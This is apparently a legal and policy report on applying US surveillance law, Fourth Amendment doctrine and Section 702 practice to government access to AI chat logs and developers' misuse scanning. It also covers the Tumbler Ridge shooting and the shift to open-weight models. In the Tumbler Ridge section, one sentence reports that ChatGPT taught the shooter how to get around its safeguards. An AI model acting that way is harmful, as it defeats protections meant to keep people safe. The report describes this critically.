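Courts have mostly accepted Section 702 collection, but some have been stricter about what officials do with the results. The leading case concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent US resident whose emails the government collected incidentally. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the collection. It also held that each later search of the stored messages was a separate Fourth Amendment event and had to be lawful in its own right, as Just Security explains. The court sent the case back to the trial court to establish what searches the FBI had run.

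Judge Hall ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant to search for Hasbajrami's messages. Her opinion, which the government released in January 2025, was the first to require one for such searches. She reasoned that officials could otherwise collect and store messages without warrants, then search them whenever they liked. But she refused on separate grounds to exclude the evidence, according to an ACLU lawyer quoted in The Blaze. The ACLU (2026) reported that the Second Circuit heard the appeal on 28 April 2026. The court appears not to have ruled yet.

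If Hall's reasoning is upheld, it could also apply to a government database of reports about AI users. An agent might need a warrant to search the database for an American's name, even if the government had obtained every report lawfully. But her ruling does not help the government defend a filter on all users, because the collection in Hasbajrami's case began with a foreign target.

### Whether a conversation with an AI model is private

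The Fourth Amendment restricts a government search only if it intrudes on something a person can reasonably expect to keep private. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose that protection for some information they give to a company, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dial. Under this "third-party doctrine", a user who types a prompt into a developer's system might have no constitutional complaint if the developer gives that prompt to the government.

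The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) makes that argument much weaker. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police got a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of it around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous location records for 19 devices, then more detailed records for nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Court ruled six to three that obtaining his location records was a search, even though Google held them and the police looked at only two hours of his movements. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

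Justice Elena Kagan compared the location records to emails and documents, which users reasonably see as their own even when stored on Google's servers. The ACLU of Massachusetts points out that this comparison was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind other courts. The comparison is still a strong sign of how the majority would treat a saved conversation with a chatbot. Before the ruling, lawyers on a panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* argued that these conversations may be even more sensitive than location records, because people use them to discuss their health, beliefs and relationships.

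The government could answer that an email company only carries a message, whereas an AI developer receives it. Kagan wrote that Google's users had not "truly shared" their locations in the sense of wanting someone else to see or use them, but a person who asks a chatbot a question does want the developer's system to use it. The user would probably reply that wanting a machine to answer a question is different from wanting employees to read it, let alone the police. That reply seems stronger for an ordinary chat than for one that passes through several outside plug-ins, since the Perkins Coie panel thought the use of such plug-ins might weaken a user's claim.

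### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a package and invited federal agents to look inside. The Supreme Court held that the agents did not need a warrant to look at what the employees had already found, because the agents learned nothing new. Under this private-search rule, a developer can read its customers' prompts for its own reasons and show the government what it found.

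The rule does not apply if the company is acting as the government's agent. Lu sets out the different tests federal appeals courts use to decide this. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits ask whether the company was performing a public function, whether the government compelled the search, and whether the two cooperated. Meeting any one of these conditions is enough.

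Most of the relevant cases involve images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they know of them, but does not require companies to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned a customer's files, because no law had compelled the scan. In another case, the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for searching. Companies can therefore establish a private motive fairly easily. However, the Tenth Circuit recognised in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that a company with some private purpose may still be a government agent.

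### Opening a file that only software has flagged

Even when a company searches on its own initiative, officials may view only what the company has already viewed. This limit is hard to apply when no employee has looked at the file. Google converts each known abuse image into a hash, a string of letters and numbers that identifies it like a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of customers' files. An employee or contractor has seen the original image, but often nobody at Google has opened the customer's copy.

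In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a police officer needed a warrant to open email attachments that only Google's software had flagged. The Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Maher* (2024), as did the Fourth Circuit in *United States v. Lowers* (2026). The Fifth and Sixth Circuits allow officers to open a file flagged as an exact match without a warrant, and the Eleventh Circuit joined them in July 2026. The Tenth Circuit ruled against the government in *Ackerman*, where a government agent had opened an email that AOL had not examined.

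The courts that have allowed officers to open a file without a warrant have all relied on a close match to an image that somebody had already seen. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) involved looser matching. Google's software flagged about 220 of Stephen Johnson's files, and it could flag altered copies and videos that contained only part of a known video. A detective opened three or four of the files before he asked for a warrant. The court said it knew of no ruling that allowed officers to open an inexact match without a warrant, and it declined to decide whether they could.

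A misuse classifier is even further from the cases the government has won, because it estimates whether a new conversation resembles dangerous ones rather than comparing a prompt with one that an employee has already read. An official who opened a flagged conversation would usually learn a great deal that nobody at the company knew. Even the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits would therefore probably require a warrant if no employee had reviewed the flag.

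Getting that warrant would also be harder than in the abuse cases. A judge must find a "fair probability" that the search will produce evidence. In Johnson's case, the magistrate thought the detective had established probable cause without describing anything he had seen in the files. But if only one classifier flag in 5,000 is correct, as in the earlier illustration based on Anthropic's published error rate, the probability based on a flag alone is 0.02 per cent. Investigators would need other evidence, or a company employee would have to read the conversation first.

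### Lu's case against compelled inspection

Lu applies these rules to cloud providers. Her Fourth Amendment argument has five premises:

1. A company acts for the government if it searches because the government requires it to and has no independent reason of its own.
2. The leading cloud providers monitor how much computing customers use, but have given no public sign that they examine what customers' models contain. If a new law made them start, they would struggle to claim a private motive.
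3. Customers who encrypt their data or use confidential computing have taken deliberate steps to keep it private, much like someone who locks a briefcase.
4. The third-party doctrine may remove protection from billing and usage records, but not from encrypted content.
5. Customers have not consented to such searches, because none of the leading providers' terms says that it will monitor their content for the police.

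Lu concludes that a law requiring providers to report objective usage figures would probably be constitutional, but that one requiring them to inspect encrypted content might force them to carry out unlawful searches. The argument about unlawful searches is much weaker for model developers than for cloud providers, because many developers already scan prompts for their own purposes.

Law professor Orin Kerr objected in 2001 to the idea behind the third premise. He argued that encryption cannot create a right to privacy because it is like writing in a code or a foreign language, and the Fourth Amendment has never stopped officials from working out what a text means. Lu cites the reply that an encryption key does more than obscure a message, because it shuts out everyone who doesn't have the key, and nobody can realistically guess it.

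Kerr's objection is strongest where the government lawfully holds encrypted text and decrypts it. It applies less well to a law that forces a provider to retrieve the text from a customer's protected machine. After *Chatrie*, Lu may not need the premise that encryption creates the privacy claim. If a document on a company's server is private because it belongs to the user, the claim exists without encryption, though encryption strengthens it.

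The consent objection has some support in court. A federal judge in California held that a man had consented to Microsoft's search of his cloud folders by accepting its terms, and a Minnesota court reached a similar result about Dropbox. Other courts compare an online account to a rented room, where the tenant keeps his rights against the police even if the landlord may enter. Kerr (2025) argues that terms of service should have little or no effect on Fourth Amendment rights. *Lowers* took the same approach. According to ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026), the Fourth Amendment still limits the government's access even when a user has agreed to let the provider scan.

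Consent could matter more for AI developers, some of whom reserve the right to notify the police. In one New York case, a judge distinguished between terms that mentioned law enforcement in passing and terms that made clear the company would actively help it. She held that using a service under clear enough terms could amount to consent. A developer that clearly discloses its cooperation with police might therefore weaken its users' rights.

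### Reports and decryption tools as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Providers could object on this ground on their own behalf, without having to show that the government had searched a particular customer.

Courts generally allow the government to require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Lu thinks a customer's name, payment details and total computing use would meet this test. A requirement to report that a model could help criminals would be harder to defend because the provider would have to make a judgement. She criticises the 2024 Commerce proposal for this reason. It would have made reporting depend partly on what a model might be able to do, but it included no method for deciding this.

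Lu's last argument is about forcing a provider to write a tool that breaks its own encryption. Some courts have treated computer code as speech when it expresses ideas, including encryption code that academics wanted to publish. Lu argues that a provider's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy, so forcing it to write the tool would make it send a message it rejects. The government would then have to show that its demand was narrowly tailored to a compelling need. She thinks a demand for a tool that opened every customer's data would probably fail this test, because very few customers are building dangerous models and those few could encrypt their data themselves.

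The free-speech argument is the least certain part of Lu's case. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. Some scholars respond that code that only performs a function is not speech. A secret decryption tool also communicates nothing to the public, so it is an awkward example of a forced message. A provider could more simply object that the government had made it break a promise to its customers, but that is not obviously a free-speech objection.

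### Three possible laws

Congress could ask companies for much less than a search of every prompt. The table applies the rules above to three hypothetical laws.

| Law | Would the company be searching for the government? | Could officials read the report without a warrant? | Is there a free-speech problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers report every customer above a compute threshold | No | Probably | Probably not |
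| Developers report dangerous use they already know about | Probably not | Probably, if it covers only what an employee has read | Possibly, if "dangerous" is vague |
| Developers scan every prompt and report matches | Probably | Doubtful | Possibly, for the same reason |

The threshold law is the safest because the provider would report figures it already uses for billing. *Chatrie* creates a small risk. The Supreme Court has protected even location records that phone companies make for their own business, because those records reveal so much about a person's life. A monthly total of operations reveals very little, especially about a company. But if the law required a minute-by-minute log of what a small customer was doing, a court might decide that the log is protected.

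A law requiring providers to report dangerous use they know about could follow the one on abuse images, which has survived challenges in several appeals courts. Google alone sent 547,875 reports under that law in 2020, or about 1,500 a day. An AI law would be harder to apply because trained staff can usually recognise an abuse image, while experts disagree about whether a biology question is dangerous. Congress could reduce this problem by listing specific conduct, such as seeking instructions for making a nerve agent.

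The private-search rule would also limit what a developer could usefully send under such a law. If an employee had read only one exchange but the company sent a month of the account's history, officials would probably need a warrant to read the rest. This would protect users from some over-collection of the kind Upstream's bundles caused, but only if the rule were enforced.

A duty to scan every prompt would face the most serious challenge. Under the Sixth Circuit's test, the developer would be a government agent because the law compelled the search. In the Ninth Circuit, a developer that had always scanned could argue that it was still scanning for its own purposes, so the result might depend on where the case arose. The search would also cover every customer without individual suspicion. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Chatrie* that the government had already searched Chatrie's data when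 it made Google "rummage" through it. By that reasoning, an automated scan would be a search even if no official read the prompt, but no other justice joined his opinion.

The government could cite *Jacobsen* in response. The agents in that case also tested a white powder from the package, and the Supreme Court held that the test did not invade anyone's privacy because it could show only whether the powder was cocaine. A filter that flagged only illegal images might qualify under the same reasoning, because nobody has a right to possess them. The reasoning applies poorly to a filter for dangerous prompts, which would also flag lawful questions and pass on what the user wrote.

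The better defence is public safety. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld testing railway workers for drugs and alcohol without a warrant or individual suspicion, because impaired workers could cause terrible accidents before anyone noticed the impairment. Courts have upheld airport screening on similar grounds. A government that wanted to find people designing a pandemic virus could make a serious case that the danger is greater and that no other method would find them in time.

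But airport screening looks for a few kinds of object at a particular place, and passengers know about it. A scan of all prompts would examine people's private thoughts at home. Courts are also less likely to uphold safety searches whose main purpose is to gather evidence for prosecution. A scan would be more likely to be upheld if it covered only a few catastrophic weapons, and if the developer responded to a match by withholding the answer instead of reporting the user to the police.

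Congress could instead require developers to scan only the accounts of foreigners abroad. The government could then use the same legal defence it used for Upstream, but it would also face the same problem of telling who is foreign. A developer has more information about an account than a device on a cable can collect, but an American travelling in Spain could still look like a Spaniard, and a business account might serve people in both Spain and the United States.

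Users would have difficulty enforcing these limits even when a search violated them. Johnson's conviction stood because the detective relied in good faith on a magistrate who told him he needed no warrant. The Fourth Circuit upheld Lowers's conviction because the connection between the unlawful search and the later evidence was too remote. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, predicted that the ruling would not help Chatrie either. Excluding evidence matters even less to an intelligence agency that never plans to bring a case. The most effective challenge would probably come from a developer that refused to scan, as Yahoo refused its directives.

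### Why voluntary scanning faces fewer limits

Under these rules, a developer may scan every prompt without a warrant and give the police what its employees find, provided that other laws allow the disclosure. The same scan, with the same software and staff, might be unconstitutional if Congress ordered it. A government that wants the information therefore has a reason to encourage companies to scan rather than require it.

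The difference rests on a sensible principle. The Fourth Amendment exists to restrain the government's greater power. A developer can close an account but cannot imprison anyone, and a customer who dislikes its rules can look for another service. The principle is less convincing when the company routinely passes its findings to the government, and when most leading developers scan their customers' use.

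Government encouragement can also bring a private search under the Fourth Amendment. Some of the rules in *Skinner* only permitted railways to test their workers, but the Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results. A court could view a law similarly if it gave developers immunity for reporting users and threatened them with liability for missing a dangerous one, even if it never ordered them to scan. The Sixth Circuit left this argument open in *Miller* by distinguishing Google's duty to report from a law that would "compel or encourage" it to search.

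Congress could reduce the harm from mistakes by setting rules on how accurately developers must scan, how long they may keep prompts and who must review a flag. But the more closely it directs the scanning, the easier it becomes for a defendant to argue that the developer was working for the government. Congress could avoid much of this problem by leaving the decision to scan with the developer and regulating officials instead, requiring a warrant before any agency opened a conversation that no employee had read. This would extend the rule of the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits nationwide, and the protection would not depend on proving why the company had searched.

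## What the collected data were used for

Officials can use a stored message for purposes nobody had in mind when the government collected it. Intelligence from Section 702 helped stop a plot to bomb the New York subway, but the FBI also ran tens of thousands of improper searches of the data in connection with civil unrest. Outsiders can trace little of this record to Upstream, because the government usually reports the results of Upstream and PRISM together.

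### The terrorism cases

The best public evidence of the programme's benefits is the 2014 review of terrorism cases by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members could see classified material. In about 30 cases, Section 702 provided the first lead to an unknown plot or suspect. In about 20 others, it helped an existing investigation. The board counted well over 100 arrests. About 15 cases had some connection to the United States, and about 40 involved only people and plots abroad.

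Most of the cases came from a list of 54 successes that the intelligence agencies compiled after the Snowden disclosures. The list covered both Section 702 and the bulk collection of phone records. The agencies therefore chose most of the evidence, and a list of successes cannot show how often surveillance produced nothing useful.

The strongest example the government has made public began in September 2009, when the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. Someone in the United States wrote to the courier, asking urgently and in coded language how to mix ingredients for explosives. The NSA told the FBI, which identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver. Agents followed him as he drove to New York, where he and others planned to bomb subway lines within the week. Zazi realised the agents were tracking him and returned to Colorado, where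 they arrested him. He later pleaded guilty.

In a second, less impressive public case, the NSA was following an extremist in Yemen and found that he was in contact with Khalid Ouazzani in Kansas City. The FBI then linked Ouazzani to al-Qaeda associates who had planned to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. All of them pleaded guilty to supporting al-Qaeda or trying to, but the plotters had already abandoned the plan at an early stage.

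The board accepted that an ordinary FISA order might have been enough in some cases. A judge would probably have found probable cause against an al-Qaeda courier. But an application could take weeks, and the NSA might have missed Zazi's emails if it had still been preparing one when he sent them. FISA allows emergency surveillance before a judge approves it, though this would have helped only if officials had already recognised the courier's case was urgent. Section 702 is most useful when the government is following many people and does not know which will matter.

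### What the newer figures measure

In 2023 the majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board again concluded that Section 702 made the country safer, but it also found "serious risks to, and actual intrusions upon" people's privacy, Lawfare reported. According to figures the board's staff published in April 2026, 59 per cent of the articles in the 2024 editions of the President's Daily Brief, a summary of intelligence for the president, contained Section 702 information that the NSA had reported, rising to 63 per cent in 2025. Section 702 also contributed to 24 per cent of the NSA's intelligence reports in each year.

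These figures show that officials rely heavily on the programme, but not what they would have missed without it. The figures include an article whether an intercepted message was its main source or only confirmed what the agencies already knew. A share of articles is a poor substitute for the thorough method of assessing the value of counterterrorism programmes that the board asked the government to develop in 2014.

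Specific cases are better evidence. According to the board's staff, Section 702 helped the agencies uncover a plot inspired by the Islamic State group to attack a concert in Europe, and local police arrested the plotters. The FBI also used it to discover Chinese attempts to hack an American transport hub, and warned the operators of its network. Both accounts come from the agencies, and too little detail is public for outsiders to check them.

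### How much came from Upstream

None of these accounts identifies Upstream as the source. In the Zazi and Ouazzani cases, the NSA was watching an email address, which it could have done through Upstream or PRISM. The figures for the daily brief combine the two programs.

The FBI's own successes are even weaker evidence about Upstream. At least as of 2014, raw Upstream data stayed with the NSA, so an FBI agent searching the bureau's Section 702 database was searching messages from PRISM. The NSA could still send the FBI finished reports that included information it had found through Upstream.

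In 2017, the NSA gave up "abouts" collection and deleted most of its stored Upstream internet messages, yet Section 702 still contributed to most articles in the daily brief eight years later. This is indirect evidence that the broadest part of Upstream was not essential to the programme as a whole. The remaining collection may still be very valuable, because it can reach targets who use foreign email services, but the public evidence does not show how much it adds.

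### Searching for Americans

The NSA collected Zazi's emails incidentally, because he had written to a target. Officials told the board in 2014 that messages involving someone in the United States were among the most important they collected in terrorism cases. The law forbids targeting Americans, but one purpose of the programme is to find out who in the United States is in contact with foreign targets.

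In 2014 the board did not know how many such messages the government held. It recommended yearly counts, including a count of Upstream internet communications that began or ended in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, people were still complaining to Congress about the lack of data before it renewed Section 702 in 2024.

The agencies usually keep these messages until the storage period ends, even if they contain no foreign intelligence. An FBI agent can therefore search them later for an American's name, email address or phone number. In 2014, two of the board's five members considered such searches relatively unintrusive because they collect nothing new. But a search can show the agent private messages that the government obtained without a warrant.

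Such searches have helped prevent violence. In 2023 the FBI disrupted a potentially imminent attack by an American who had researched specific infrastructure sites, less than a month after it first identified him and searched for him in Section 702 data. The evidence that these searches help solve ordinary crimes is much weaker. In a passage of its 2023 report selected by the Brennan Center, the board said that the FBI had "struggled" to give examples of criminal investigations in which the searches had unique value.

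The FBI now uses far fewer search terms for Americans than it did in 2022.

| Year ending 30 November | Search terms for Americans used by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The FBI began removing duplicates with the 2022 figure, so earlier totals are not comparable with later ones. According to ODNI, the method has not changed since, so removing duplicates does not explain the decline in the table. The 2025 increase, which ODNI calls slight, was 34 per cent.

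The totals are still a rough measure of how many Americans the searches affected. One person may account for ten search terms, including a name, a passport number and several email addresses, and the legal definition of an American includes companies. If the FBI runs 50 searches as a batch and one concerns an American, it counts all 50. But the totals leave out searches that staff ran through the "participant" filter without recording them.

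The 2024 law requires agents to write down a reason and get approval before searching the data for an American, and the Justice Department audits every search afterwards. In the law's first year, auditors found that 98.66 per cent of the searches followed the rules. Compliance was much worse from November 2020 to December 2021, when agents ran tens of thousands of improper searches about civil unrest alone.

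Justice Department officials suggested that the restrictions may also have discouraged useful searches, because paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment could put agents off. There is anecdotal evidence that some staff now read through the data by hand instead. That would keep the number of searches low, but could expose more people's messages than a search would.

All these figures describe the wider programme, not Upstream. In 2025 the FBI had access to data from only about 3 per cent of Section 702 targets. A count of searches in Upstream data would have to come from the NSA, but the government combines the number of terms the NSA used to search message contents with the numbers for two other agencies, and publishes only the total, which was 7,724 in 2025.

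### Purposes widened by law and by practice

Congress widened the programme in 2024 by adding the international drug trade to the legal definition of foreign intelligence. Under the rules the FISC approved in April 2025, generally only the NSA and the CIA may search the raw messages collected for this purpose, and both agencies face extra limits on sharing evidence of ordinary crimes. The government told the court that these limits would keep the collection from becoming "an instrument of ordinary crime control".

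The agencies were already using Section 702 against drug traffickers, so the new law partly formalised existing practice. In March 2025 John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, told Congress that Section 702 was responsible for 90 per cent of his agency's successful interceptions of synthetic drugs. The court had not yet approved collection on the drug trade, so that intelligence presumably came from targets the agencies had chosen under other topics.

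The 2024 law also requires at least one agency's rules to allow checks on all foreigners applying to travel to the United States. These checks are based on a travel application rather than suspicion of a particular person. The board's staff explained that the law does not require the government to check every traveller, but thought that current practice might fall short of what Congress wanted.

Congress narrowed another purpose in the same law. The FISC had approved rules that let the FBI search Section 702 data even when its only aim was to find evidence of ordinary crimes. The new law bans such searches except to deal with a threat to life or to find material that the government must preserve or disclose in a court case. Searches for information about Americans under the court-case exception rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. These searches can turn up evidence that helps a defendant,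 so the increase is not necessarily a sign of abuse.

The searches about civil unrest had no such legal basis and broke the rules. Overseers discovered them only afterwards, much as they discovered the NSA's improper searches of Upstream data. A law can also widen a programme too far, but its opponents can read it and a court can attach conditions before the new use begins.

FBI searches for politically sensitive people and groups, including politicians, journalists and religious organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. This increase is hard to judge because agents may have run some of the searches to protect people targeted by foreign hackers, and the total does not separate these from the rest.

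### Tumbler Ridge and reports to the police

AI developers' records could also be put to new uses, and a dispute in Canada has already raised the question of when a developer should go to the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that investigators found the shooter had made threats on ChatGPT.

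British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). The province alleges that OpenAI had flagged the conversations before the attack but did not warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

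If that is true, the case for a report was strong. The company would not have needed to scan anyone else's conversations, because it already had the warning. But the claim that one call would have prevented the shooting is as hard to test as the agencies' claims about Section 702. The police would have had to find the shooter, take the threat seriously and have legal grounds to act. One terrible case also does not show how many other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody.

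A stored conversation can also be evidence against the developer. For *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) interviewed an American journalist who had revealed some of the shooter's exchanges and had learned that ChatGPT taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. A phone company has much less to fear from the contents of its customers' calls. When a developer refuses to release a conversation, it may be protecting the user's privacy, its own legal position or both.

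British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the attack (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The lawsuit may provide another way to get the records, because an American court can order a company to give evidence to its opponent.

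American police could seek such a conversation with a warrant. A Section 702 directive would not help, because an ordinary local shooting falls under none of the approved topics. Access also depends on retention rules. Anthropic keeps flagged consumer chats for up to two years, the same limit that applied to Upstream's internet messages after the 2011 ruling. If a developer has kept nothing, no legal order can recover past conversations.

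Sharma has asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The change could require developers to report threats to the police, or it could penalise companies whose products help an attacker. The second option would not necessarily involve giving the police any conversations in advance.

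A reporting law could define which threats count and what the police may do with the reports. If developers lower their own reporting thresholds for fear of lawsuits, the police will receive more conversations without any public decision about how they may use them. Systems built to find people designing weapons could gradually become a source of tips about ordinary crime.

The FBI's experience suggests that rules on how collected data are later used can work even while collection grows. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of Section 702 targets rose by 30 per cent, while the number of search terms the FBI used for Americans fell by 87 per cent. A law on AI reports could similarly require officials to record a reason and get approval before searching old reports for someone's name. It could also ban searches for unrelated crimes unless someone's life was in danger.

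## How users move away from monitored providers

Upstream and AI monitoring both depend on a few companies handling most of the activity the government wants to watch. People could not easily keep their messages off American cables, but they could make them unreadable with encryption, which spread quickly after 2013. A model developer, by contrast, can read every request it receives, but users who dislike that can send their requests elsewhere.

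### Why foreign messages crossed American cables

Network operators route traffic largely by price and spare capacity, so a message does not always take the shortest path. American companies built much of the early internet backbone, and many popular services keep their servers in the United States. An email between two people in neighbouring countries could therefore pass through an American cable, which is partly why AT&T had so many foreigners' emails to give the NSA.

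The sender of a message does not choose its route and usually never learns what it was. A target who suspected that the NSA was watching American cables could stop using email, but could not send his messages by another route. This gave Upstream reliable access to traffic, whether or not people liked American products.

### What encryption did to the cable tap

In 2013, an agency tapping a cable could read much of what it copied. According to *Looking back at the Snowden revelations* (2019), the vast majority of text messages at the time went over unencrypted SMS or poorly encrypted chat services. WhatsApp did not yet have default end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

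Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had tapped the private links between large internet companies' data centres, a practice separate from Upstream. According to New America's *Case Study #1*, companies worried about their security and their reputation with foreign customers, and began encrypting traffic across their services. In 2014 Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, turned on HTTPS for all of them. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, so anyone listening in gets "nothing but useless random characters" (The Intercept, 2014).

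The network company Sandvine measured how encrypted web traffic changed in the first year after the Snowden leaks, and its figures appear in Silicon UK's *Encrypted Web Traffic Spiked Since Snowden Leaks*.

| Region | Encrypted share before | Encrypted share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.47% | 6.10% |
| United States | 2.29% | 3.80% |
| Latin America | 1.80% | 10.37% |

The shares were still small, but they grew faster abroad than in the United States. Later data from the Chrome and Firefox browsers showed that more than half of web traffic was encrypted, Computerworld reported, even though only 20 per cent of the million most visited sites supported HTTPS. Most traffic goes to a few large sites, so a handful of companies could protect a majority of it without their users doing anything.

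Encryption hides both the selector and the text of a message, so Upstream's equipment can neither find a target's messages nor read them. The NSA can still see which machines are communicating and when, but this may not reveal who is communicating, because thousands of people may use the same mail server. Some email remains readable because two mail services can encrypt a message between them only if both support encryption.

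Encryption hurt PRISM much less than Upstream, because an ordinary email company holds its users' messages in a form it can read. If a target uses an American service, the NSA can send the selector to that company instead of relying on the cable tap. If a foreign service encrypts its traffic well, the NSA cannot read it from the tap, and an American directive cannot compel the company to help. Outsiders do not know how much of this traffic the NSA can decrypt by other means, so they cannot tell how much readable traffic Upstream has lost.

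### Europe's courts and American surveillance

Foreign governments and courts could also object to the surveillance itself. Since 1995, European Union law has generally barred companies from sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The European Commission has made three deals that treat US data protection as adequate, and the EU's highest court has annulled two of them. Both cases grew out of complaints about Facebook by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner.

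| Arrangement | Begun | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | 2000 | Annulled in 2015 (*Schrems I*) |
| Privacy Shield | 2016 | Annulled in 2020 (*Schrems II*) |
| Data Privacy Framework | 2023 | In force, with an appeal pending |

The European court objected to American surveillance laws and to Europeans' lack of any remedy in court, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), published by noyb, Schrems's own campaign group. The 2020 judgment discussed PRISM and Upstream by name. Although Wikimedia could not get an American court to rule on Upstream, Schrems got a European court to rule on its consequences because he was challenging a company's transfer of data and did not have to prove that the NSA had read his data.

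To meet the court's objections, President Biden created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. noyb points out that the new court sits inside the Justice Department and owes its independence to an executive order that a president can change. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the 2023 framework partly over the new court's independence. The EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025, according to Wery's *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (2025). Latombe appealed, and Microsoft has joined the proceedings on the Commission's side, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026).

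In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and noyb argues that the framework collapsed when the FTC lost its independence. American and European officials disagree with noyb. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports one Commission official as saying that the ruling mainly affected the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. That is a fair answer on Upstream, since the FTC never supervised the NSA, but it does not address noyb's complaint about the review court.

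The framework also gives the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) a role in checking the safeguards, as PCLOB's *Events and Press* notes. The board had only one member in April 2026. Schrems was preparing another challenge but had not filed it by 19 November.

More than 3,700 organisations had joined the framework by then. If the court annulled it, many could fall back on standard contracts that EU law also accepts, although since 2020 they have had to check whether surveillance in the receiving country undermines those contracts.

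No reliable figure exists for how much business American cloud companies lost because of the Snowden disclosures. The companies have grown enormously since 2013, but they might have grown faster if the disclosures had not happened. Their investment in encryption and Microsoft's decision to defend the framework suggest that they feared losing European customers, but are weaker evidence that many customers left.

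The same rules cover personal data in a prompt that a European company sends to an American AI developer. If an American law required developers to report prompts to the government, Schrems or Latombe would have a new argument, and European customers would have a reason to look for a European supplier.

### Why training is harder to move than use

A government can watch the training of the largest models far more easily than their use, because training needs so much hardware in one system. By the earlier calculation, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 38,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each draws up to 700 watts:

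38,000 × 700 watts ≈ 27 megawatts

The cluster would draw roughly as much power as 20,000 American homes use on average, before any cooling. A developer could use half as many chips for twice as long, but its model would come out three months later, and three months is a substantial lead in this field. Few organisations can afford such a cluster, and suppliers, power companies and neighbours are likely to notice it.

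Running a finished model takes much less. Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the number of chips needed to hold the model is:

2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 20

The model would need some additional memory to run, and serving many users at once would take more chips. But 20 chips are about 1/1,900 of the number in the training example and less than 3 per cent of the number that triggers the November 2026 chip-access rule. Smaller models need even fewer.

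The government can use a rule on large training runs to find out who is building a powerful model, but the rule provides almost no information about who uses the model once the developer publishes it.

### How far behind downloadable models are

How much a user loses by leaving a monitored service depends largely on how good the alternatives are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best downloadable model. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was 177 days behind.

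The gap widens between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November and fell further behind every day after. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the gap has averaged four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, estimated a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles public tests, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

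For most people who want to avoid monitoring, using a model that is a few months behind is a small disadvantage. They may not pay more, because Chinese downloadable models are "drastically cheaper to use", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

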